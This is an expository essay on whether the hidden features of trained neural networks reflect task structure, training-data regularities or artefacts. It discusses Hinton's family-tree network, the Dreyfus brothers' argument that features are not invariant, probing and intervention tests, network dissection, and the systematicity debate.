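# Do the hidden features of trained neural networks show the structure of the task or only the training data?

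## Hidden units, features and the question about them

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements, called units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these strengths by adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. People who examine the trained network often find internal parts that respond to a property they can name. For example, in a network that has learned who is related to whom in a family, the activity of one unit may vary with a person's generation, although the examples contain no mention of generations.

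Since the 1980s, researchers have disputed what such a finding shows. The unit may reflect how kinship works in general, a pattern that happens to hold among the people in the examples, or a quirk of the network and its training. The difference matters in practice because a unit's name helps predict what the network will do with a new family only if the property it names carries over to that family.

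### Units, weights and training

Units fall into three classes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes them: input units receive the information, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie in between. Every connection has a weight, a number that is positive if activity in the sending unit raises the activity of the receiving unit and negative if it lowers it. To find the activity of unit j, the computer multiplies the activity yᵢ of each unit that feeds it by the weight wⱼᵢ on the connection, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

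xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ  and  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The result, yⱼ, is the unit's activity level, or activation. If a layer has six units, their six activations at any moment are the coordinates of a point in a six-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

Training starts from small random weights. For each example the designer supplies the desired activity dⱼ of every output unit. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences, ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)², over all output units and all examples. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented backpropagation, a method for calculating how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. For an output unit, the derivative of E with respect to the unit's total input is (yⱼ − dⱼ) yⱼ (1 − yⱼ), and multiplying that by the activity of a sending unit gives the derivative for the weight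 between the two. A hidden unit has no desired activity, so backpropagation calculates its share of the error from the layer above. It takes the derivative for each unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies it by the connecting weight, and sums the results. After working back to the input, the procedure has a derivative for every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E.

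No one specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. If it comes to respond to generation, it does so because this helped lower the error on the training examples. Training therefore more or less ensures that the feature is useful on those examples, but any further claim about it needs an argument.

A hidden unit also need not stand for only one thing. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1989) separates local representations, in which a single unit stands for each concept, from distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units stands for a concept and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He warns that both terms describe a relation between a network and a descriptive language, so the same network can count as local under a new vocabulary. Likewise, a feature is a unit, or a direction or region in activation space, that someone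 takes to stand for a property, and the interpreter supplies the vocabulary for naming that property.

### Hinton's family-tree network

The standard example is a small network described in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). In earlier demonstrations of distributed representation, sensible generalisation depended on the experimenter choosing similar patterns for similar concepts. Hinton set out to show that a network could learn such patterns itself.

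Hinton invented two families, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve members in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart (Colin's is Alfonso). A fact about a family is a triple of person, relation and person, such as Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer. There are twelve relations, from father and mother to nephew and niece, and 104 combinations of a first person and a relation have an answer. *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, a later paper by Paccanaro and Hinton on the same problem, counts 112 triples. The totals are consistent because the two children in each tree have two aunts and two uncles apiece. A child's two aunts make two triples but only one combination, for which Hinton's network had to give both answers at once, and the same is true of the uncles.

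The input contains no information about how people are related. Each person has one input unit, which is on for that person and off for everyone else, so Colin's input is no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandfather's. The 24 person units feed a group of six hidden units, and twelve relation units feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve hidden units, which feeds another six, and these feed 24 output units, one per person. The network should respond to Colin and has-aunt by turning on the outputs for Jennifer and Margaret and leaving the other 22 off. All information about the first person has to pass through six units, too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit.

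Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases and held out the other four. After 1,500 passes through the training cases, it answered all of them correctly, with every right output above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2. He ran the procedure twice, from different random weights, and tested each network on the four held-out cases with a laxer cut-off of 0.5. One network got all four right and the other got three. The test was small, and the people in it also appeared in the training cases. Paccanaro and Hinton later reported that the 1986 system had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from its training set.

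The features are visible in the weights. Only one person unit is on at a time, so the total input to a hidden unit in the first person group is simply the weight from that person, apart from any constant bias. Twenty-four weights therefore give the unit's response to everybody. The weights of unit 1 mainly separate the English from the Italians, while most of the other five units respond to a person much as they do to that person's counterpart. Unit 2 varies with generation, and has an intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 varies with the branch of the family. (In 1989 Hinton gave branch to unit 4. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so this matters only if both texts describe the same set of weights, which is unclear.)

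Features like these let a network store many facts at once through what Hinton calls micro-inferences, for example that the father of an Italian is Italian and that the father of a middle-aged person is old. With enough of these, the network can derive the answer to a question about Colin from Colin's features and those of the relation. Because of the sharing between the two trees, the network also had a slight tendency, in every held-out case, to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

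None of the six person units coded sex, even though sex is an important part of kinship. Hinton thought this was probably because of the relations he had listed. Each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the second person, since an aunt is always female, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relation units served only to predict the sex of the second person. Hinton wrote that including a word such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the first. So the features depended on which questions he chose to train on, as well as on the families.

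Hinton could read features directly from the weights because the network was tiny and its inputs were simple. Larger networks require other methods, such as probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For the family trees, one could train a probe to predict nationality from the activity of the six person units. If the probe succeeds, the units contain that information, but later layers may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to test whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. If unit 1 represents nationality, then forcing it to its Italian value while the input is Colin and has-aunt should shift the answer from Jennifer and Margaret towards their Italian counterparts, Angela and Gina.

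### Three rival answers

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the family-tree network generalises correctly because its hidden features "capture the underlying structure of the task domain". Hinton was more cautious in his own paper of the same year. He wrote that good generalisation shows that the structure in the network agrees with the structure people attribute to the domain. He would have liked to add that the training set implicitly contains the information about how to generalise and that the network had correctly extracted it, but this would require a general theory of how anyone ought to generalise from examples, and he knew of none.

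His caution is compatible with at least three explanations of units such as those for generation, nationality and branch. Such a unit may reflect task structure, meaning the relations that hold in every case the task covers, including cases absent from the training data. Generation is the best candidate because in any family a father belongs to the generation before his child's, so a unit that codes generation should also help with families absent from the examples.

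Alternatively, the unit may reflect a data regularity, a statistical pattern in the training examples that may or may not hold elsewhere. Nationality seems to be a pattern that does not. The rule that an Italian's father is Italian has no exceptions in Hinton's data only because nobody in one tree married into the other, and a single mixed marriage could create one. The input also does not mention Italy. The examples contain only two sets of people with no relations between them, and "nationality" is an outsider's name for that division. Even the better candidate can be given a name that implies more than the data show. Hinton's 1989 account describes the same property sometimes as generation and sometimes as age. The two trees do not distinguish them, but in a real family an uncle may be younger than his nephew.

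Hinton answered the simplest version of this account, in which the network only stores which people tend to occur together. In each held-out case, the first person was negatively correlated with the right answer because the two had never occurred together in training, so a procedure that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done very badly. This rules out simple association, but the network could still have relied on subtler regularities peculiar to two trees of identical shape.

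The remaining possibility is that the unit is an artefact, a reproducible pattern that arises from the interaction of the data with the network or the analysis tool, and is neither structure in the domain nor random noise. Lens flare in a photograph is a familiar example. Hinton's training procedure also produced artefacts. To make the weights easier to interpret, he shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that only weights which helped to reduce the error stayed large. As a side effect, two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights, each half the size that a single unit would have had. This happened because the shrinkage in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights, and (½w)² + (½w)² is only half of w². The duplication came from the shrinkage rule and not from anything about families, but someone who found such a pair might conclude that the property they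 represented was important enough to need two units.

### What a structural feature should survive

A single trained network cannot settle which account is right, because under any of them a unit's activity may match generation across the training examples. To tell the accounts apart, researchers change something and check whether the feature is still there. Other sciences have long worked this way. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described using several means of determination to "triangulate" on one phenomenon, and called a thing robust if it stays invariant across them. A feature that reflects task structure should survive at least the following changes.

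- Further training data. Someone could go on training Hinton's network with more families, or with the relation "spouse", and see whether unit 2 still codes generation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer), argued in 1988 that features of this kind need not capture the essential structure of a domain, because further training can change them.
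- A new seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights. Hinton trained two networks but displayed the weights of one. In their later system Paccanaro and Hinton found that different starting points led to different solutions, which almost always generalised equally well. Equal performance is thus no guarantee of equal features.
- Another architecture. That later system had no hidden layers. It represented each person by a short list of numbers and each relation by a matrix that turns one person's list into another's. With three numbers per person, the English and the Italians still fell on opposite sides of a plane, and the third number came close to coding nationality by itself.
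- Inputs unlike the training data, such as a family with four generations or a marriage between the two trees. Hinton's four held-out cases were not a test of this kind, since they came from the same trees as the other hundred.
- Another analysis tool. A feature that shows up in a diagram of the weights should also show up with a probe or under intervention, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list.

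Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a feature reflects the structure of the task. Nationality appeared in both architectures, yet it has the weakest case of any of the features for being part of kinship in general. Both systems learned from two unconnected trees, so a regularity of those trees would have appeared in both. Soler's *The Solidity of Scientific Achievements* reports a similar warning from the philosopher Mieke Boon that although scientists treat reproducibility, stability and invariance as signs that they have found something real, none of these establishes truth.

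A failed test can also mislead. A second network might represent generation across three units, so that no single unit matched unit 2, while a probe could still recover generation from the whole layer. Anyone who claims that a feature is or is not invariant has to say whether they mean the single unit or the information in the layer.

The evidence can be grouped largely by which of these changes the researchers made, so this report takes it in that order, starting with the Dreyfus brothers and further training. Some of the work involves no new training, namely reanalyses that look for the same features in the data without a network, and theorems on when a network's behaviour determines its internal representation.

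## The Dreyfus argument that features are not invariant

The passage on features comes late in an essay about the history of AI and is aimed more at an old philosophical view than at Hinton's network. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call this view rationalist. It holds that understanding a domain means having a theory of it, which identifies elements that stay the same across contexts and states abstract principles about how they relate. In their account, Plato expected such theories in mathematics and perhaps in ethics, but not in everyday skills. Leibniz expected them everywhere, and regarded the unwritten know-how of a trade as another theory, only more complex and particular. The founders of AI inherited Leibniz's wider version and set out to write down the elements and principles of ordinary life for a computer. The philosopher Philip Brey explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) that this programme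 often rests on the assumption that whatever people can know of the world consists of definite, independent elements.

Neural networks interested the Dreyfus brothers because a network might behave intelligently without containing a theory of its domain. Hidden units with recognisable meanings put this in doubt. If a network trained only on examples develops units that represent a person's generation and branch of the family, a rationalist can claim that it has found the elements of the domain by itself. The brothers therefore had to explain why finding features in a network is not the same as finding a theory.

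### Their remarks on the family-tree network

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that some nodes (their word for units) in Hinton's network correspond roughly to features that people use, but that most have no semantic interpretation at all. Even when a node does correspond to a feature, its activity also depends on other features, whereas a feature in a symbolic representation is simply present or absent. Hinton's description supports the claim of rough correspondence, since he called unit 1 only "primarily" concerned with nationality. The claim about most nodes is harder to check. In his 1986 paper, Hinton interpreted four of the thirty hidden units (three person units and one relation unit), but he displayed the incoming weights of only twelve. The other eighteen may have interpretations that he did not give.

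The brothers also objected to the choice of kinship as the domain. They argued that people constructed kinship out of features such as generation, so a network that learns kinship is unusually likely to learn features that people recognise. This is a fair warning against generalising from the example. But in making it, the brothers concede that generation is part of how kinship terms work, so a unit that codes generation reflects more than the interpreter's imagination.

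Most seriously, they reported that, according to calculations with Hinton's model, the network seems to learn its associations "without any obvious use of these everyday features" when it starts from some random initial weights. If so, the task does not require the features. But they gave no data or reference, and did not say how many sets of initial weights they had tried or whether they had looked at combinations of units as well as single units.

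A modern rebuild of the network suggests that this last omission matters. The undated web page *Family trees / kinship task* describes a network with the same layer sizes as Hinton's, trained from ten random starts. Six of the ten networks learned all 96 training facts, and the ten averaged 1.9 correct answers on four held-out facts. The page displays the six person units of one successful network. Three of them separate the English from the Italians, and two of those three also help to separate the branches of the family. Two other units respond to generation, one most active for the grandchildren and the other for the grandparents. The layer as a whole carries nationality, branch and generation, which shows that a network can contain the everyday features without having a separate unit for each. The rebuild cannot settle the 1988 claim, because its units use a different activation function,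 its training minimises a different error, and the page interprets only one of the ten networks.

### The argument in steps

The main argument does not depend on these remarks about kinship. It applies to any successfully trained network made of layers of on/off units with connections that run only forward.

1. Each node in the first hidden layer turns on for some set of input patterns, including patterns that never occurred in training, and stays off for the rest. Someone can invent a name for this set and describe the node as a detector of the "highly abstract feature" so named.
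2. Each node in a higher layer turns on for some set of patterns in the layer below, so it detects a higher-order feature. Any trained network therefore has a complete description in terms of features.
3. Suppose someone teaches the network one more association, for an input that it had answered wrongly. At least some nodes must then detect something different from before.
4. A feature that belonged to the essential structure of the domain would not change because of one more lesson about that domain.
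5. So the features that the altered nodes used to detect were not invariant structural features, and a theory of the domain could not rest on them.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus state all of this except the fourth step, which they leave implicit.

Descriptions of this abstract kind are easy to produce. If a node turns on for four hundred patterns that have nothing else in common, we can still invent a word for the set. Hinton had described units in much the same way two years earlier. To avoid the question of whether a network really understands what "old" means, he suggested specifying the people for whom a unit is active, so that each unit divides the people into two groups. But he also thought a good division should help to express the regularities of the domain. The brothers' abstract features need not meet this standard, since even a network that had memorised a random list of pairs would have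 them. So even without retraining the network, we can draw one part of the brothers' conclusion, that having a description in terms of features does not show that the domain has a structure for those features to capture.

### What one more association has to change

The retraining step is easier to assess with a small example, a unit with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. With weights (1, 1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5, the sum is x₁ + x₂, so the unit detects "x₁ and x₂", turning on only when both are 1.

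Now someone trains the unit to turn on for the input 101 as well, where the sum is only 1. Weights of (2, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5 achieve this. The sum is now 3 for 101 and 110, which turn the unit on, but only 2 for 100 and 011, which don't. Training the unit on one more input has changed its feature to "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", as the brothers claimed would happen.

A network with a hidden layer can learn the same association in another way. Suppose that hidden unit A detects "x₁ and x₂", hidden unit B detects "x₁ and x₃", and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from A and a weight of 0 from B. At first the output is on exactly when A is on. To learn the new association, the network only has to raise the weight from B to 1, which leaves both hidden units unchanged. The table gives the four inputs with x₁ = 1; when x₁ = 0, the hidden and output units are all off.

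| Input | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | off | off | off | off |
| 110 | on | off | on | on |
| 101 | off | on | off | on |
| 111 | on | on | on | on |

"Some nodes" of this network have still changed, but only because the output unit is a node. Whenever a network's answer to an input changes, at least one output unit must respond to a different set of inputs. But the dispute is about hidden units, and the retraining step can fail for them.

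Hidden features do have to change when they do not distinguish the new case from the old ones, or when they distinguish it in a form that the output unit cannot use. The first problem would arise if the network had only unit A. The inputs 100 and 101 would both leave it off, so no adjustment of the output weights could separate them. The second can arise even with both hidden units. Suppose the network must next learn to turn the output off for 111 while keeping it on for 110 and 101. The weight from A would have to exceed the threshold by itself, and so would the weight from B, but their sum would have to stay below it. This is impossible because the threshold must be positive for the output to stay off when A and B are both off.

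A good set of features should therefore absorb many new facts without changing. Hinton gave the example of an imaginary new person called Jane. A network that has learned enough to code Jane as old, and that already relates the ages of wives and husbands, will predict that Jane's husband is old too. It has learned about Jane by using features it already had. If the feature were just the list of people who activate the unit, adding Jane would have changed it, but the unit still stands for being old. Requiring the list to stay the same is therefore too strict a test of whether a feature has survived.

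However, backpropagation changes the weights into the hidden units as well as the output weights. Hinton considered it an advantage of distributed representations that a weight change for one concept also affects what the network has learned about similar concepts. Hidden features may therefore shift even when the new training does not require it. The studies of further training discussed later address how far they shift in practice.

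In a commentary the same year on a paper by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the brothers defined a context-free feature, roughly, as the part of the input that determines a unit's activity whatever the rest of the input is. They argued that a hidden unit can have a meaning without detecting anything context-free. The three-input unit detected a context-free feature before the extra lesson, when x₁ and x₂ determined its activity whatever x₃ was. Afterwards x₃ mattered too, since 100 left the unit off and 101 turned it on. But being context-free in this sense is not the same as surviving further training. The person units in Hinton's network receive no input from the relation units, so their response to Colin is the same whatever the question about him. The wiring guarantees this, so it would remain true however much further training changed the weights.

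### Errors, falsehoods and approximations

The retraining step also requires an input that the network answers wrongly. If the network already answers every case in the domain correctly, there is no such association to teach, and the argument does not apply. Researchers have since studied small networks that solve a whole domain. Hinton's two training runs illustrate both situations. One network missed a held-out fact, so it still had something to learn about the two family trees. The other answered every case correctly, so only a wider domain, such as one with a third family, could have given it something new to learn.

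The Dreyfus brothers could reply that outside small artificial tasks nobody has a list of all the cases, so nobody can know that a network has no errors left. That is a good reason for caution about any feature, but it does not establish their conclusion, because it shows only that a feature might have to change after the next example.

The new association must also be true for the change to count as evidence against the old feature. If the right rule in the example is "x₁ and x₂", then training the unit to turn on for 101 teaches it a mistake. Likewise, teaching Hinton's network that Colin is his own uncle would probably change some units, but generation would still be part of kinship.

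Even a true lesson may improve a feature instead of discrediting it. The old and new features of the three-input unit agree on seven of the eight possible inputs, including every input in which x₃ is 0, so the old feature was a good approximation and exactly right within that range. Hinton compared this kind of learning with science. Before chemists could state laws, they had to group substances that looked very different under terms such as "acid" and "salt", and apparent exceptions to a law can often help refine the definitions. Revising the definition of "acid" does not show that chemistry has no structure. Hinton admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because scientists would not normally accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical laws.

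Smolensky made a similar point about explanation in general, in his reply to the commentaries on his paper. He compared the relation between symbolic and network accounts of thought to the relation between Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory. The basic elements of Newtonian mechanics do not strictly exist according to quantum theory, yet physicists cannot do without Newtonian explanations. He held that an approximate theory can still explain things if the more accurate theory implies that it holds approximately in a certain range of circumstances. By the same standard, an early feature can explain a network's success on the cases it covers well, even if later training replaces it.

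Dreyfus and Dreyfus partly answer this. They accept that physicists build theories gradually, starting from simple, isolated systems, but they think this works because lawlike relations presumably underlie all physical phenomena. Successive approximations can converge only if there is a structure of this kind, and they dispute that everyday life has one. Following a feature through many lessons would therefore be more informative than checking whether one lesson alters it. If true lessons alter it less and less, that suggests a stable pattern in the domain, or at least in the data. If it keeps changing as much as before, the brothers' view becomes more plausible. We can't tell from their argument which will happen.

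### What counts as the same type

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also raised an objection that applies even to a network that makes no mistakes by its designer's standards. A network generalises if, after enough examples, it gives the same output to new inputs of the same type. The designer has a definition of the type in mind and counts any answer that doesn't fit it as a failure. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that when the network gives an unexpected answer, one could equally well say it has been acting on a different definition all along. They compared this with intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. Each sequence has more than one possible continuation, but most people agree on which one seems simple and reasonable.

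The problem arises for the three-input unit if the training examples cover every input except 100. Suppose the unit has to turn on for 110, 101 and 111 and stay off whenever x₁ is 0. The rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" fits all seven examples, and so does the simpler rule "x₁", which a unit with weights (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 would follow. The rules disagree only about the missing input, 100. Now let x₁ mean that a person has a ticket, x₂ that she has a passport and x₃ that she has an identity card. Airline staff may want the longer rule, and a theatre usher will want the shorter one. Brey gives the everyday example of someone who has only ever eaten apples indoors and has to decide whether they are also edible outdoors. Everyone knows that they are, but nobody learns this from the examples alone.

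Designers can narrow the choice with an architecture that permits only certain generalisations, so that enough examples rule out all but one. According to the Dreyfus brothers, such a network has the intelligence that its designer built into it for one context, but lacks the common sense to adapt to others. This is partly true of Hinton's network. He gave it so few hidden units for the people that it favoured representing them by shared properties, but he did not specify which properties.

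This objection rests on an idea from Wittgenstein's later philosophy that any analysis of a situation into elements reflects the purposes for which people make it. Wittgenstein held, for example, that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the simple parts of a chair. The Dreyfus brothers inferred that a network can learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shares human needs, desires and emotions and has a humanlike body. Brey finds the claim about the body implausible for abstract thought, since people who lose the use of their limbs can still reason and calculate. He finds it more plausible that people first develop abstract thought from bodily skills.

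A defender of structural features can accept that people's purposes determine the task but deny that they determine which features hold across it. A chair has no simple parts in an absolute sense, but if a carpenter asks which pieces separate at the joints, the answer does not depend on anyone's wishes. Similarly, people chose to classify relatives by generation, but once they define a generation by descent, a father belongs to the one before his child's regardless of their purposes. Once someone has specified the task, there is a fact about whether a feature holds in all its cases, and a network may or may not have that feature. Dreyfus and Dreyfus come close to granting this when they write that toy problems leave no question about what a reasonable generalisation is.

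This is the best reply to the point about purposes, but it works only for tasks that someone can specify well enough to determine the correct answer in every case. That is easy for addition or for kinship in two invented families. Nobody has produced such a specification for knowing what to say to a friend who has just lost her job, and the Dreyfus brothers suspected that none exists. If they are right, researchers can still ask whether a network's features match the distinctions people draw in such situations, but they have no complete set of right answers for testing whether the features hold across the whole domain.

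## What reading features as symbols commits one to

The Dreyfus brothers compared the nodes of Hinton's network with the features of a symbolic representation. But someone who calls unit 2 of that network a generation unit need not mean that it is a symbol. They could be making any of the four claims in the table, which are listed from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | What it means for unit 2 | Evidence it needs |
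|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The unit's activity varies with a person's generation | A probe that predicts generation for inputs outside its own training set |
| Use | The network relies on this information to answer questions | Worse answers after an intervention that removes the information and changes little else |
| Representation | The unit stands for generation, so it can be wrong about someone's generation | Wrong answers that improve when someone corrects the unit's value |
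| Symbol | The unit's states keep their identity wherever they occur and combine by rule | Correct handling of new combinations, and a mechanism that explains it |

The Dreyfus argument that features are not invariant applies mainly to the last row. Even if further training would change a unit, that unit can still correlate with generation now, and the network can still rely on it.

### From correlation to use

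Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed tests for the claims in the first three rows. She draws her criteria of information, use and misrepresentation from theories of representation in the philosophy of cognitive science.

Her information criterion concerns how much the activations h reduce uncertainty about a property Z, measured by the mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Here H(Z) is the uncertainty before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy error is never lower than H(Z | h), so it gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Half of Hinton's 24 people are Italian, so nationality has an uncertainty of 1 bit if each person is equally likely. If a probe predicts nationality with an expected error of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9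 bits about it.

In Hinton's network, anyone who knows which person an input unit stands for can look up that person's generation. A probe trained on the input layer could do the same if its training data included at least one question about each person. The hidden units cannot contain more information about the person than the input does. They can only put that information into a more convenient form, so a successful probe of the hidden units does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

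Testing whether a network uses information about a property requires an intervention, and Harding sets two conditions for it. The intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, and it must leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. A probe is plausible if it could model how the later layers read the activations. If those layers are linear, for example, the probe should be linear too. If the network's answers get worse after such an intervention, it was using the information.

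The rebuilt family-tree network shows why it matters to consider every plausible probe. Three of its person units separate the English from the Italians. If someone set one of these units to a neutral value and the answers stayed the same, the network might still be using nationality, because a probe could recover it from the other two units.

Harding illustrates the other condition with the language model BERT, which has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" or "wave". Suppose a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer prefers "waves". This doesn't establish that BERT uses grammatical number, because the same change may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could explain the result. Harding accepts that nobody can fully meet her conditions in practice. Which probes are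 plausible is an open problem, and an experimenter can't check every other property.

### How a unit can be wrong

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for the philosopher Fred Dretske, meaning that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. But one reason to talk about what a network represents is to explain its mistakes.

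In Harding's invented example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher tests this by changing the activation until the output of plausible probes moves towards "noun", while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the suggestion was a good one. If its judgement does not improve, the mistake probably has another source.

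The test depends on the researcher's labels, so it can help choose between rival names for a unit, such as "generation" and "age" for unit 2. Suppose the network has to learn about a family in which Tom is younger than his nephew, and it gives wrong answers about Tom. One researcher corrects unit 2 towards the value for Tom's generation, and another corrects it towards the value for his age. If only the first correction improves the answers, "generation" is the better name. On Hinton's original cases, both researchers would have made the same correction, so the test could not have distinguished between the two names.

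Some philosophers would not make the possibility of misrepresentation a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representation does not need to include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for deciding when a language model's internal states count as beliefs. Harding herself describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. But anyone who drops the criterion still has to explain why a unit stands for generation and not for age, and errors are one of the few things that could settle that question.

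A feature can meet all three criteria without reflecting task structure. Nationality would probably meet them in Hinton's network. A probe would find it, erasing it should make the network confuse people with their counterparts in the other family, and correcting a wrong value should bring the answer back to the right family. Harding defines a task as a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, so her tests show what a network represents when it processes those inputs, but not whether the property matters for kinship in general.

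### Single units as concepts

The word "feature" often covers two things that philosophers separate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its content, what it is about. (In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain trained networks by their internal causal mechanisms.) In the terms used so far, a feature is the vehicle and a property is the content. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle at once.

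A single unit is a weak candidate for the vehicle, at least in image classifiers. Freiesleben (2023) says in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. These conditions roughly match the claims of correlation and use. He applies the conditions to network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017.

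In network dissection, people outline objects and other concepts in a set of images. Researchers then record where in each image a channel (a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places) is most active. They score the match by dividing the area shared by the outlined and active regions by the total area the two regions cover. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as representing a concept if the score was above 0.04. Their best examples reached only about 0.30.

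These scores slightly understate the overlap. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 0.30 means that they share about 46 per cent of their area, because 0.46 / (2 − 0.46) is about 0.30. But a score of 0.04 means that they share less than 8 per cent, which is a very low threshold. In ResNet, the network in which the method found the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of the units exceeded it, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane".

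Removing individual units also had modest effects. In a follow-up study, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average, although by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. This does not follow, because the units may duplicate one another. If they do, removing one leaves 36 with the same function, and removing all of them might do far more harm than the separate results suggest.

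Some evidence suggests that units are not arbitrary. Bau and colleagues found that rotating the channels in activation space, which replaces each one with a mixture of several, reduced the match with human concepts. But networks do not seem to need selective units. Freiesleben reports experiments by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who trained networks with an extra loss term that either encouraged or discouraged units from responding to particular classes. Discouraging this selectivity could improve performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. Together these results count against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but not against the idea that concepts correspond to directions or regions in activation space.

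### Constituents and rules

The strictest standard for a symbol comes from the debate that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn started in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they began with an ability they called systematicity. Anyone who understands the English sentence "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". On the classical view, in which thinking is manipulating symbols, this is because both thoughts have the same constituents in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks (the usual name for neural networks in this debate) could not explain systematicity unless they implemented a classical symbol system.

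In Hinton's network, Jennifer has one unit in the input layer and another in the output layer, and the two share no weights. Training the network on the fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt changes the weights into her output unit, but backpropagation doesn't change the weights from her input unit because that unit is off. So nothing in the design ensures that a network that can name Jennifer as Colin's aunt can also name Colin as Jennifer's nephew. Similarly, unit 2 codes the generation of the person in the question, but the generation of the person in the answer depends on other units with other weights. If both kinds of unit exist, they aren't two occurrences of one symbol.

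David Chalmers objected that the argument would apply to every neural network, including one wired to imitate a symbol processor, and presumably also to the brain. Others observed that a programmer can write a classical system that recognises "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". So neither architecture guarantees systematicity, and systematic behaviour alone does not prove that a network contains symbols.

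A more direct test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Tim van Gelder, is whether a complex representation can occur only if its constituents occur too. Written sentences pass, since nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". Smolensky's tensor product representations show how a network can encode the same thought without explicit parts. A tensor product multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. Suppose that the list (1, 2) stands for John, (3, 1) for Mary, (0.6, 0.8) for the role of lover and (0.8, −0.6) for the role of beloved. Multiplying each person by a role and adding the two products gives

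John as lover + Mary as beloved = [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6] + [2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6] = [3, −1; 2, 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The network would hold the thought as four activities, 3, −1, 2 and 1, and no unit or group of units is reserved for John. But the information about him is still there. Multiplying the matrix by the lover role gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is John's list again, and multiplying it by the beloved role gives Mary's. "Mary loves John" would produce a different matrix from the same four lists. Chalmers also showed that a network can process distributed representations of complex expressions correctly without first extracting their parts. A network of this kind could meet Harding's criteria for representing John and still fail van Gelder's test for containing a symbol for him.

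Smolensky falls between reading features as representations and reading them as symbols. In his comparison with Newtonian mechanics, symbols are approximate descriptions of activity whose exact laws hold only at the level of the units. Terence Horgan and John Tienson took a similar position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They accepted that networks contain representations that help explain what the networks do, but denied that these follow exact rules like the steps of a program. Kenneth Aizawa objected that one can always give exact rules for a network that can be described in terms of representations. Marcello Guarini replied that such rules are beside the point if they don't help anyone model cognition. The same objection applies to the brothers' highly abstract features.

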